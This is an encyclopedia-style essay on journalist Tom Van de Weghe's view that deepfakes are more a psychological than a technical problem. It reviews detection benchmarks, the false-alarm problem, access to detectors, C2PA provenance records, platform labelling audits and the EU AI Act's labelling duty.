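# Tom Van de Weghe on detecting deepfakes and the limits of technical fixes

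## Van de Weghe's position and the views it competes with

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with deep learning, a kind of machine learning built on neural networks, to pass as real. Tom Van de Weghe, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT in Belgium, spent the academic year 2018–19 at Stanford University studying deepfakes and how newsrooms could defend themselves against them. He came away with a list of technical defences but doubted how much they could do. Fake news, he told the innovation company nexxworks in November 2019, is "much more a psychological problem than it is a technological problem". His wording implies that the problem is still partly technological, but the interview's headline, *Fake news is a psychological problem rather than a technological one* (2019), drops the "much more" and makes him sound more absolute than he was.

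Only a handful of his statements on deepfakes are public, all from 2019 and early 2020. This interview is the fullest.

### From Beijing to Stanford

Before working on deepfakes, Van de Weghe was a foreign correspondent. He set up VRT's Beijing bureau in 2007 and worked there until September 2012, then ran the Washington bureau until the end of 2016, according to his biography from Fonds Pascal Decroos, a Flemish fund for investigative journalism. In 2018 the John S. Knight (JSK) Fellowships, a Stanford programme for journalists, selected him for a ten-month stay starting that September. *Deceit Gets Smarter. Can Truth Keep Up?* (Béchard, 2019) describes his project there as writing material that newsrooms could use to identify deepfakes and stop them from spreading.

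Van de Weghe's worries came partly from reporting in China. In 2008, police in Henan province beat him and his crew at the roadside while they were reporting on the local HIV epidemic. They took his camera, and the government later returned it with the tape erased. At Stanford he was looking into how AI could be used to silence reporters with less effort and less bad publicity. "Imagine China creating a deepfake of a journalist or a dissident saying anything," he told Béchard, pointing to the country's vast archives of surveillance video.

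When Chinese legislators were drafting a ban on distorting a person's picture or voice by technical means, he also warned that a regime could call a truthful video a deepfake and prosecute the people who made it. The advantage a dishonest person gains when real evidence can pass for fake is now called the liar's dividend.

### Two clips

Unlike a deepfake, a shallowfake is a clip that someone has made misleading with ordinary editing and no AI. The best-known case at the time involved Jim Acosta, CNN's White House correspondent, who was arguing with President Trump when an aide reached for his microphone. The website Infowars distributed a version with the movement of Acosta's arm sped up, so that he appeared to strike her. The White House cited the video when it revoked his press privileges. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who works on tools for detecting online deceit,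 told Béchard that this was the most worrisome altered video he had seen.

The other clip comes from the Flemish socialist party, then named Socialistische Partij Anders, which commissioned a deepfake of Trump urging Belgium to pull out of the Paris climate agreement. The party wanted to start a discussion, and at the end of the video the fake Trump admits that he never said any of it. Many viewers believed it anyway and responded with outrage.

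Both cases fit Van de Weghe's claim fairly well. A reporter lost his access to the White House over a crude edit, and people were fooled by a clip whose makers disclosed that it was fake, so the quality of the forgery did not decide the outcome in either case. Both are anecdotes, though, and Béchard gives no count of the viewers who fell for the Trump clip. Some of them may have stopped watching before the end, in which case they were fooled because of inattention rather than a wish to believe. The disclosure also makes the clip an unusual example of a deepfake. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has compared dictionary definitions of "deepfake" and found that they differ on this point, since one mentions malicious use and the other does not.

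### The argument, and whose words it is in

The published interview consists of highlights from a longer podcast conversation. Laurence Van Elegem, the interviewer, mixes direct quotes with her own summary, and readers could easily mistake some of her sentences for Van de Weghe's.

Van de Weghe's case for taking deepfakes seriously began as an answer to sceptics. He recalled that academic staff at Stanford at first accused him of being a "typical journalist fear monger", and many people told him that Photoshop had made fake pictures possible long ago. He granted that this was "completely true" but replied that the technology had since become more powerful and its products harder to detect, so people should start from distrust online. The tools had also become cheap and simple, and he gave the popular Chinese face-swapping app Zao as an example. He argued that if basically anyone can make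 a deepfake, then "anyone could be a victim, not just movie stars or politicians".

Van Elegem gives the technical defences only in paraphrase. She lists a blockchain record of where each part of a clip came from, a cryptographic watermark, and Sherlock AI, a detector built by Stanford students. She then quotes Van de Weghe's objection that "humans are the weakest link here." People who can look up a clip's origin will not necessarily do so, he said, and he blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who sees a clip that confirms their opinion of a person will not feel inclined to question it, even with the tools at hand.

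Between these two passages, Van Elegem says that technology is not the root of the fake news problem and so cannot be the whole solution. This is the neatest statement of the thesis in the interview, but Van de Weghe's own claim is narrower. He says that a tool that viewers must choose to use will fail when they don't want to use it. This is a good objection to a provenance record (a record of where a file came from and how it was changed) if people have to open it themselves. It is a much weaker objection to a detector that a platform runs on every upload before anyone sees it. Whether such a detector can be good enough is a technical question that doesn't depend on confirmation bias.

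Later developments support his point about access. In May 2025, Verheyden reported for VRT on a Google app that makes realistic video with sound, in *Vernieuwde AI-app van Google die realistische video's mét geluid maakt*. People shared an estimated 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, according to News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale*. More recent victims include people who are not especially famous. In August 2026, Ghent's university hospital had to warn the public about deepfakes in which medical professionals seem to recommend health supplements, according to Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes*. None of these figures measure how many people believed what they saw.

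### A person lying

Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Brown Institute for Media Innovation, was developing software that lets an editor change the transcript of a video and then alters the footage to match. He admitted to Béchard that people could misuse it to make someone appear to say things they never said, but he still thought deepfakes were a relatively minor threat. The problem, he said, "is fundamentally a person lying", and most people who spread lies with video use real footage and misdescribe it.

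If he is right about the proportions, even a perfect detector would miss most of the deceptive video in circulation, because nothing in those files is fake. Newsrooms offer some support for this. Bryant (2018), in *The universe of people trying to deceive journalists keeps expanding*, reports that Micah Gelman, the Washington Post's director of video, regarded misrepresented images, such as old or unrelated photographs presented as current scenes from Syria, as the more common trick. For deepfakes themselves, Agrawala expected an "arms race" in which detection methods keep improving. Yiannis Kompatsiaris, of the EU-funded project AI4Media, used the same phrase in an article that the European Commission published in March 2026, and added that there is no single solution.

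Agrawala attributes the problem to people who lie, while Van de Weghe attributes it to people who believe the lies. If liars are the problem, new software changes little, because they could already deceive people without it. Van de Weghe's remark about access suggests a reply, although he never put it this way. A liar can misdescribe real footage only if some exists. A harasser who wants to ruin a private person usually has none, but can make fake footage with a cheap app.

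Nor was Van de Weghe hostile to the technology itself. He told Béchard that it had helped him to meet people at Stanford who saw synthetic media (the neutral name for AI-generated or AI-altered media) as a good thing for storytelling. To nexxworks he listed uses he approved of:

- dubbing films into other languages and making series more cheaply
- education, with the example of a Florida museum that "revived" Salvador Dalí to talk to visitors
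- sales training with lifelike scenarios, and company news read by an AI presenter
- correcting a wrong name or statistic in a journalist's recording without recording it again

The last of these is close to what Agrawala's software does. It is also the most delicate, because viewers would take the recording to be real when the broadcaster had silently changed its reporter's words. Van de Weghe added that newsrooms would have to take care that this did not "turn too dark". VRT has since chosen to label AI and deepfakes in its own broadcasts, using a scheme it shares with the commercial broadcaster Play. VTM is also adopting the scheme.

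### An overstated threat?

Six days after the nexxworks interview, the researchers John Bowers, Tim Hwang and Jonathan Zittrain drew a different conclusion from much the same psychology. Writing in Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (2019), they called the threat of deepfake disinformation real but "broadly overstated". They argued that propagandists are practical, and that text and crude photo edits already work well for them. They also argued that people who accept a conspiracy theory mostly do so because they want it to be true, so flimsy evidence is enough for them and polished evidence would win over few others. They expected detection to improve and public awareness to grow, and they pointed out that the alarm was old, since the Wall Street Journal had warned about audio-visual "morphing" in 1999. In their view, the years of doctored content since then had taught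 people some scepticism.

This argument is awkward for Van de Weghe because he supplies half of it himself. His case against technical fixes rests on people's habit of not questioning clips that confirm what they already think. But if they have that habit, they will not question a badly made clip either, and it is hard to see why better fakes matter so much. His case for alarm rests on the quality of the fakes, so it weakens the more he relies on the audience's habits.

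The two are compatible only if realism and bias reinforce each other. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* argues roughly this in reply to Hwang and to Keir Giles, a British Russia specialist who had called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". It says people tend to believe what they see and hear, especially when they cannot detect anything artificial, and believe it still more when it matches their views. If so, a better fake would also persuade some people who were not already willing to believe it. Only an experiment that varies realism and prior belief separately could settle how large this effect is.

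The reply is stronger on harm. It cites Deeptrace Labs, which found about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them sexual, and 99 percent of those with women's faces inserted without consent. In April 2018 a sexual deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread across India within two days. Strangers sent her death and rape threats and published her home address, and she stopped writing for months. Bowers, Hwang and Zittrain had conceded that deepfakes would hurt people in this way, but treated it as a separate problem from disinformation. This kind of harm does not fit Van de Weghe's account very well either. His statement that "anyone could be a victim" covers Ayyub, but confirmation bias explains little of what happened to her, since such a video can humiliate and endanger its target even if viewers know or suspect it is fake.

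### Newsrooms that were not ready

The "overstated" argument came with a large concession that deepfakes make journalism harder. Careful newsrooms do not report on material they cannot confirm, so in the first hours after a deepfake appears, only less scrupulous sites cover it. A government can also dismiss a genuine leaked video as a deepfake and draw its publisher into a forensic dispute that nobody wins. Bowers and his co-authors proposed an expert hotline to which newsrooms could send suspect footage, public updates while a verification is under way, and more data from the platforms about where a clip first appeared.

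Heather Bryant, a journalist and developer affiliated with the JSK programme, had raised this alarm in July 2018, before Van de Weghe's fellowship began. She asked editors and experts how newsrooms were preparing and found that they mostly were not. A survey by the International Center for Journalists had found that 71 percent of journalists used social media to find stories, while 11 percent used tools to verify what they found there. Only 5 percent of newsroom staff had a degree in a technology-related field. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics then at Dartmouth College, told her that a handful of people in the world could probably authenticate such material, and that newsrooms that used to give him a day for an analysis now wanted it in hours. The editorial director of the Half Moon Bay Review in California, which had a newsroom of five, said he had neither the people nor the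 technology to verify material quickly enough.

Bryant said newsrooms had to identify sophisticated fakes, educate audiences without making them apathetic or more mistrustful, and keep the technology from casting doubt on true stories. In its strongest form, her warning is that most people will never check a clip, so professionals have to do it for them, and in 2018 the professionals could not.

Van de Weghe's fellowship project was aimed at this same gap, so his practical work is closer to Bryant's position than his remark about psychology would suggest. But the remark also implies a limit to what she was asking for, because a viewer who does not want to question a clip may not want to hear a newsroom's correction of it either. Van de Weghe did not say this himself.

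### What he has said since

There is little on record from Van de Weghe after the interview. In 2020 he gave European broadcasters a talk, *Staying on top of deep fakes* (2020), subtitled "an opportunity", and in March of that year he led the European Broadcasting Union's *Fake News and Deepfakes Micro-workshop* (2020). He also gave an online lecture on deepfakes in TU Delft's *Spotting Bullshit* series. The lecture's date is uncertain, and the announcement is in the organisers' words rather than his.

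There is no known public statement by Van de Weghe about deepfakes from 2023 or later. His recent work is about China. Van de Weghe and De Vos (2025) interviewed the Chinese ambassador to Belgium that August in *VRT NWS sprak met Chinese ambassadeur*. His May 2026 keynote, Techorama's *How 5000 years of history is shaping the AI era* (2026), was about how China has used technology to build power. The conference's biography of him, Techorama's *Tom Van De Weghe* (2026), mentions deepfake detection only as something he studied at Stanford. His long conversation with Michiels (2026) in June 2026, *Het idee dat we de Chinezen wel snel even zullen veranderen*, covers trade, Taiwan and European complacency but not deepfakes. At VRT, his colleague Tim Verheyden has at least partly taken over the subject, and presented the broadcaster's investigation of deepfake scam adverts on Facebook in EBU's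 *Spotlight Review #15*.

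## How far detection tools can be relied on

Sherlock AI, the Stanford students' tool that Van de Weghe described in 2019, was a detector, software that estimates from the file itself whether a recording is fake. According to nexxworks, it looked for anomalies in a video using the same deep-learning techniques used to make deepfakes. The nexxworks interview gives no accuracy figure. Van den Branden, a strategist who heard Van de Weghe's January 2020 talk to European broadcasters, noted the idea as "AI to fight AI" in *Production Technology Seminar*.

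### How a trained detector works

To train a detector, developers label each clip in a large collection as real or fake. They then run the clips through a neural network, a program that gives each clip a score based on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. When a score is off, the training software shifts the weights slightly to bring it closer to the label. After many passes, the fakes in the collection get high scores and the real clips get low ones. The developers then pick a threshold, and the detector flags any new clip that scores above it. Some detectors score single frames and average the results. Others score several consecutive frames together, so errors of movement can also affect the score.

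Nobody has to specify which features matter, which is convenient but is also the method's main weakness, because the network can pick up anything that happens to separate the two groups of clips. In the University of Luxembourg's *A race against deepfakes* (2025), the researcher Enjie Ghorbel gives the example of a model trained mostly on images with white backgrounds, which may then fail on photos with black ones.

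Detectors also help make fakes. In one common method, a generator network trains against a second network, the discriminator, which scores whether media is real or generated. As the discriminator improves, training pushes the generator to produce more convincing output. A discriminator is a kind of detector, so a forger who gets a good detector can use it to train a generator in the same way.

Researchers can also choose the clue themselves. Stanford HAI's *Using AI to Detect Seemingly Perfect Deep-Fake Videos* (2020) describes how Agrawala did this that year with Ohad Fried of Stanford and Hany Farid and Shruti Agarwal of Berkeley. They wanted to detect fakes made with lip-sync software of the kind Agrawala had helped develop a year earlier, which changes only the mouth and so leaves few traces. It is almost impossible to say B, M or P without closing the lips, so the team looked for moments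 where one of these sounds was heard but the lips stayed open. People first checked the frames by hand, which worked well but took too long, so the team trained a network on videos of Barack Obama. It caught well over 90 percent of lip-synced fakes of Obama and about 81 percent of those showing other speakers. The article does not give the rate of false alarms on real videos, and without it these figures are a poor guide to how well the tool would work in practice.

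Agrawala himself warned that deepfakes have no long-term technical solution, and that detection will get "worse and worse" as manipulation gets better.

### Who should have access

Agrawala and others have described an arms race between forgers and detectors. Bob van de Velde of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warned of "losing the arms race" after the March 2020 workshop that Van de Weghe led, according to the EBU. Zeno Geradts, a forensic researcher in the Netherlands, calls the contest a "cat and mouse game" in an article by the Netherlands Forensic Institute.

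A detector becomes easier to defeat as more people gain access to it, as Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) explain in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, written after workshops with people from newsrooms, technology companies and human rights work. If the developers publish the trained model, a forger can train a generator until its output no longer contains the trace the detector relies on. If they keep the model private but let anyone submit clips, a forger can keep submitting slightly altered versions until one passes. By the paper's arithmetic, a forger would need about 1,000 attempts on average to fool a detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time. This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is doubtful for near-copies of one clip, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

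Matthew Wright of the Rochester Institute of Technology planned a website where only credentialed journalists could check suspect videos. He explained in Times Higher Education's *Researchers struggle to defend web against ‘deepfake’ videos* (2019) that an open site would show forgers how his tool worked.

Van de Weghe, by contrast, seems to have favoured wide access to detection tools. According to EBU (2020), a summary of the January seminar that paraphrases its speakers, he asked the technology platforms to make detection as accessible as creation, which by then was open to anyone with a phone. Taken literally, the proposal would let forgers practise against the detectors without limit, and it would rely on viewers checking clips, which he had told nexxworks they would not do. He may have meant access for newsrooms, which would reduce both problems, but the summary is too short to tell.

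Leibowicz and colleagues propose tiered access to detectors. A few trusted organisations would share the strongest ones. Civil society groups would vet journalists and give them a weaker, monitored service with a query limit. These groups could refer the most serious cases for checking with the stronger detectors. The researchers concede that newsrooms in poorer countries could have little access if nobody pays for vetting there.

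Keeping detection methods secret also doesn't prevent mistakes that no forger has provoked. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, teams competed on fakes that the company had made, and Facebook then ranked them on clips from real users, which nobody had designed to beat the detectors. The team that came first on Facebook's own material, with about 83 percent accuracy, fell to 905th place on the users' clips, with about 57 percent. The winner on those clips was about 65 percent accurate.

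### Results on fakes from social media

Researchers often report a detector's quality as its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect detector gets 100 and random guessing gets 50.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, criticise most test sets for using fakes that academics had made themselves, often with outdated methods. They instead collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, through social media and the free checking service TrueMedia.org. Their collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs of 96, 87 and 95 on the older test sets, but 63, 50 and 51 on the new material. The paper gives the average drop for video as 50 percent, although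 these scores work out to about 41 percent. Both figures understate the decline, because an AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, so even a detector that fell from 100 to 50 would be useless.

Commercial products did better. The best for each medium correctly classified 78 percent of the videos, 82 percent of the images and 89 percent of the audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team had partly relied on commercial detectors to label the audio. Retraining also helped. After training on 60 percent of the collection, the best open-source video model classified 75 percent of the rest correctly, which suggests that the companies' main advantage is better training data.

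Chandra and colleagues compare these results with the accuracy of human forensic analysts, which they estimate to be at least 90 percent based on how rarely their own labellers disagreed. But the labellers could trace a clip to its source and read what fact-checkers had written about it, while the detectors had only the file, so they were not really doing the same task. The collection is also harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed, because people tended to submit clips they could not judge themselves.

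Some errors came from ordinary features of online media. Accuracy fell by 31 percent when only some of the faces in a video were fake. Background music cut the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18 percent, and forgers often add music anyway.

Results for political material are similar. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of about 75 for images and 74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones. Most of the files had low resolution, partly because platforms compress uploads, and compression changes the fine patterns that detectors depend on.

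Some of the bad scores reflect careless tuning. One image detector in the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tests labelled everything as fake after retraining, which gave it 63 percent accuracy. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned the same simple approach more carefully and reached 81 percent, almost level with the best commercial product. So detectors could be improved more than the first results suggested, at least on fakes from 2024.

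### Generators the detector has never seen

The fakes have changed since then. Older deepfakes mostly put a new face or mouth into real footage, while current generators can produce the whole scene from a written description. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test for these newer fakes, with 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 fakes from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The team made the fakes under controlled conditions, whereas those in the collections above came from social media. Each clip lasts five seconds and has no sound.

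Two detectors that had AUCs of 94 and 92 on a recent set of face swaps and talking-face fakes fell to 50 and 63 in a test of nine detectors, the best of which reached 70. Some did worse than guessing on particular generators. One had an AUC of 14 on clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, meaning it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real clips.

All nine detectors were trained on the same collection of face manipulations from 2019, and the test included no commercial products. The test therefore shows how detectors perform when nobody updates them, and is weaker evidence about what a well-funded company could do today. To check this, Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 67 to 97 on Grok and from 77 to 96 on Veo 3.1, although it was trained on neither. It did not improve on Kling 3.0. Training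 on a different generator, LTX 2.3, made the detector slightly worse overall. New data can help a great deal, but developers can't tell beforehand which data will help against which generator.

People did poorly on the same test. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76 percent of the real clips and 53 percent of the fakes. But people and detectors struggled with different clips, which is a decent argument for using both. The volunteers identified only 25 percent of the fakes from one version of LTX 2.3, about the same rate at which they wrongly called real clips fake, while three of the detectors had AUCs between 80 and 84 on that version. With Grok, people were right 77 percent of the time and most of the detectors failed.

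A detector that combines several kinds of evidence, including the motion between frames, shows the same unevenness. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) reports that it was 86 percent accurate on videos from one generator outside its training data, but that its results on Sora, Veo and Jimeng need significant improvement. On an outside test set, it correctly classified 97 percent of the clips in one category and 37 percent in another.

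Several groups are looking for detection methods that depend less on which generator made the fake. Ghorbel's group in Luxembourg trains models on real footage only and treats whatever does not fit as fake. The models therefore don't need examples of every kind of forgery, but unusual real footage, such as a heavily filtered phone video, might cause false alarms. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes a system that changes along with the fakes. Others look for new traces. *VAE Rhythm* (2026), for example, uses patterns over time that come from how a generator decodes its video.

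One recent idea is to check videos for a pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and a camera can pick this up even though viewers don't notice it. The University of Amsterdam's *How our heartbeat can betray that a video is deepfake* announces research on this signal by Geradts and two colleagues, but gives no accuracy figure. A completely generated face may have no plausible pulse. A face swap is harder to detect this way because the underlying footage shows a living person, and some of their pulse might survive. Compression could also weaken the signal in a genuine clip, and forgers who know about the signal can try to imitate it.

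### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with good accuracy can be wrong most of the times it flags a clip as fake. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 clips, of which 20 are fake, with a detector that is right 90 percent of the time on both real and fake clips. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes, but also 98 of the 980 real clips. Only 18 of the 116 flagged clips, or about 16 percent, are fake.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are among the clips. The table repeats the calculation with 78 percent accuracy, the figure for the best commercial video product in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, and then for a newsroom that checks only clips it already finds suspicious, half of which are assumed to be fake.

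| Setting (1,000 clips) | Fakes | Detector accuracy | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Platform | 20 | 78% | 16 | 216 | 7% |
| Newsroom | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

If the platform in the first row automatically deleted every flagged clip, more than four in five of the deleted clips would be genuine. The same detector is still quite useful as a first filter, because human reviewers would have to look at 116 clips instead of 1,000 and would see 18 of the 20 fakes. A platform can also raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more fakes.

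The newsroom gets much more out of the same tool because its journalists have done part of the work before they use it. Afterwards, they can also turn to forensic verification, which uses traces in the file and the recording's source, place, time and context to establish whether it is authentic. In 2019, experts at a German Fraunhofer institute helped journalists confirm that a hidden-camera video of Heinz-Christian Strache, then Austria's vice-chancellor, was genuine. A low score from a detector could not have settled this alone, since detectors miss kinds of fakes they haven't trained on. The Netherlands Forensic Institute also doesn't rely solely on its tool for detecting fake voices. The tool turns a recording into a coloured image in which manipulation shows up as a distinct pattern, and an expert has to evaluate the image before it can be used as supplementary evidence.

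### Screening by the platforms

These benchmarks support Van de Weghe's general view that technical defences will not be enough, though for a technical reason that he put less weight on. They don't support his claim about confirmation bias, because the detectors would score just as badly if every viewer were eager to check every clip. Researchers were already asking in 2019 for the platforms to do the checking, which would not depend on viewers. Wright pointed out that people "can't unsee" a video, so platforms had to stop fakes before they went viral. Edward Delp of Purdue University, who worked on detection for the US Defense Department's research agency, doubted that a label after the fact would convince anyone. That doubt is much closer to Van de Weghe's point about confirmation bias, and better detectors would not remove it.

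In November 2026, ahead of elections in Italy, France and Greece the following year, TikTok launched a narrower tool worldwide, called "likeness detection". It lets politicians and accounts with many followers find AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Kitson (2026) explains in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* that users first prove their identity through an outside service, then receive alerts about suspicious videos or accounts, which they can report to TikTok's staff to investigate. A second TikTok tool is open to everyone, but it only recognises files from the company's own apps, by their watermarks and metadata.

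YouTube has a similar system that scans uploads for a participant's face and lets them review any matches. In March 2026, YouTube extended it to a group of officials, candidates and journalists, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

This design avoids some of the weaknesses of detectors. The software only has to find clips that seem to show a particular person, and that person usually knows whether the scene took place, which no trace in the file can show. In 2020 a doctored interview with Joe Biden came to light in much the same way, when the interviewer noticed that someone had changed his question. False alarms also do less damage, because an alert leads to a review, not directly to a deletion.

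But the person who reviews the clip also has the most to gain from its removal. A politician could report a genuine and embarrassing video as a deepfake, and the platform's staff would still have to work out whether it was real. YouTube at least does not promise to remove everything its users report. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube says it will weigh requests against its protection of parody and satire, including when these target world leaders.

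TikTok's tool also doesn't cover most of the people Van de Weghe had in mind when he said that anyone could be a victim. A private person without a large following gets no alerts from it and will probably hear about a fake only after other people have seen it.

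## Provenance records and whether people check them

A detector has to assess a file without information about where it came from. The other two defences Van de Weghe described in 2019 would provide that information. One was a blockchain-based provenance tool that gives every segment of a video "a sort of smart contract", so that anyone who distrusts a clip can look up where its pieces came from. The other used cryptography to create "a digital watermark signature". nexxworks gives each idea only a sentence or two and does not describe a working system.

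### Hashes, signatures and blockchains

Both ideas start from a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The owner of a secret key combines the key with the file's hash to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the signature, and they can't make a new signature that passes the check without the secret key.

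A blockchain is a list of records, and many computers each keep an identical copy. Each block of records contains the hash of the block before it, so anyone who rewrites an old record has to redo everything after it and get the other computers to accept the change. A smart contract is a small program that is stored on a blockchain and runs automatically under fixed rules. It could hold a video segment's hash and the name of whoever filmed it, and add an entry each time someone reuses the footage.

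Like Van de Weghe, the business professor Mike Grandinetti looked to blockchains. Martin (2019), in *What the news media is doing to defend against deepfakes*, quotes Grandinetti, who thought any effective solution would probably include one. His example was Truepic, a company that used a blockchain to store signatures for video as people recorded it.

The phrase "digital watermark signature" conflates two different things. A signature is stored alongside the picture and fails verification after any change to it. A watermark is a signal embedded in the pixels or the sound, and a robust one stays readable after some editing and compression. It often carries little more than an identification number, which software can use to look up a fuller record.

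### From camera to social media

The system that companies built grew out of a conversation at Davos in January 2019, when the director of a major news organisation asked Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, what to do about deepfake videos. Within a year, Microsoft, the New York Times, and the BBC with its Canadian counterpart CBC had all started provenance projects, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024). In February 2021, Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its open standard produces records that users see under the name Content Credentials.

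Suppose a broadcaster's camera operator films a flood for three minutes. If the camera supports the standard, it saves the time and the device in a record called a manifest, ties the manifest to the footage with a hash, and signs it. An editor then cuts the footage to 40 seconds and adds a logo. The editing software creates and signs a second manifest, which lists both changes and identifies the original footage as the source. The broadcaster signs the finished clip and posts it. On a platform that supports the standard, a viewer can click an icon and trace the clip's history back to the camera.

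If a prankster later uses an AI tool to raise the water level in the clip, the hash no longer matches and the panel shows the record as invalid. But if the prankster also deletes the record, the viewer sees no icon and gets no warning.

This is close to what Van de Weghe described, including the separate history for each piece, but it doesn't need a blockchain. The manifest travels with the file, and checking software relies on a list of trusted signers. A blockchain entry would survive if someone deleted the record from the file, but it would be hard to find again because a video's hash changes when a platform compresses it.

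In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) instead recommend embedding a watermark whose number leads back to a stored copy of the manifest. Their employer, Microsoft, has an interest in the standard, but they are fairly blunt about its weaknesses and expect skilled attackers to be able to remove even the best current watermarks.

### What a valid record proves

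A valid record shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), credentials can document how someone produced a file but do not verify that the event occurred. A camera that signs its files would also sign a recording of a deepfake playing on a screen. The record's claim about the camera can also be wrong. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* reports that Nikon had to revoke its certificates because people could combine other images with authentic photos and still get a valid signature. Young and colleagues think records from ordinary offline cameras cannot give high confidence until manufacturers protect the signing keys in secure hardware.

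A record can still expose real footage with a false description. For example, a signed date from 2019 would contradict the caption "this morning". Detectors miss this kind of deception, which Agrawala thought was the usual way of lying with video.

A missing record doesn't prove whether media is genuine, because many cameras still don't sign their files and people can lose a record by accident. Young and colleagues worry that the public will come to dismiss genuine media for lacking one. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic. For example, an attacker could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photo so that platforms label the whole photo as AI-made.

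### Cameras, newsrooms and platforms

Leica and Nikon began adding support for C2PA records in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). PetaPixel tested a browser extension for reading the records and found it mostly useless because so few images online had them. In July 2025 Sony announced the first camcorder to support the standard for video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. In May 2026 Canon launched a signing system for newsrooms with Reuters as its pilot partner, and OpenAI said all its generated images now carried both a C2PA record and an invisible watermark, as the photography site PhotoWorkout reported. The BBC and CBC also attach records to media they produce or verify.

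Social media is the weak point for provenance records. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video containing one to eight large platforms, and all eight stripped it out, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, in the clip's description, where most people would probably never see it. Users can also remove the data themselves. Indicator, a publication that has audited AI labels, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere was enough to remove the metadata many services rely on.

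In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled 169 of 516 AI posts. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal use. The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

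Some of the failures came from incompatible formats. Pinterest read the C2PA data in OpenAI's files but not in Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. The test cases were also easy, because the material came from large companies that had promised to mark it, while someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark.

TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, as C2PA (2026) announced. A seat on the committee is a weak sign of what users will see, because Meta already had one when Indicator found that Meta's AI tool apparently wasn't adding Content Credentials.

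### The duty to label

The EU's AI Act now requires some of this. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes a deepfake in a role the Act covers has had to disclose it, and providers of generative AI have had to mark its output in machine-readable form, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Providers had until 2 December to start marking output from systems already on the market before the August date. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

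Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* points out that under the Commission's draft guidelines, the duty to label applies even when nobody intends to deceive. The Flemish socialists would therefore probably have to label their Trump clip today, although they wanted viewers to find out that it was fake. An anonymous forger is unlikely to comply, and the authorities would have to identify him before they could impose a fine.

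California has gone further to prevent the stripping of provenance records. As Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, the state's law requires large platforms, starting in January 2027, to detect standard provenance data, preserve it where technically feasible, and show users whether it indicates that content came from AI or a camera. This could remove a major obstacle to provenance, but it doesn't address Van de Weghe's objection that people won't use the information.

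### Do people look?

Van de Weghe told nexxworks that giving people a way to trace a clip does not mean they will use it. The obvious way to test this would be to put provenance icons in an ordinary feed without telling anyone and count how many people open them. The two main experiments on C2PA labels used an easier test instead.

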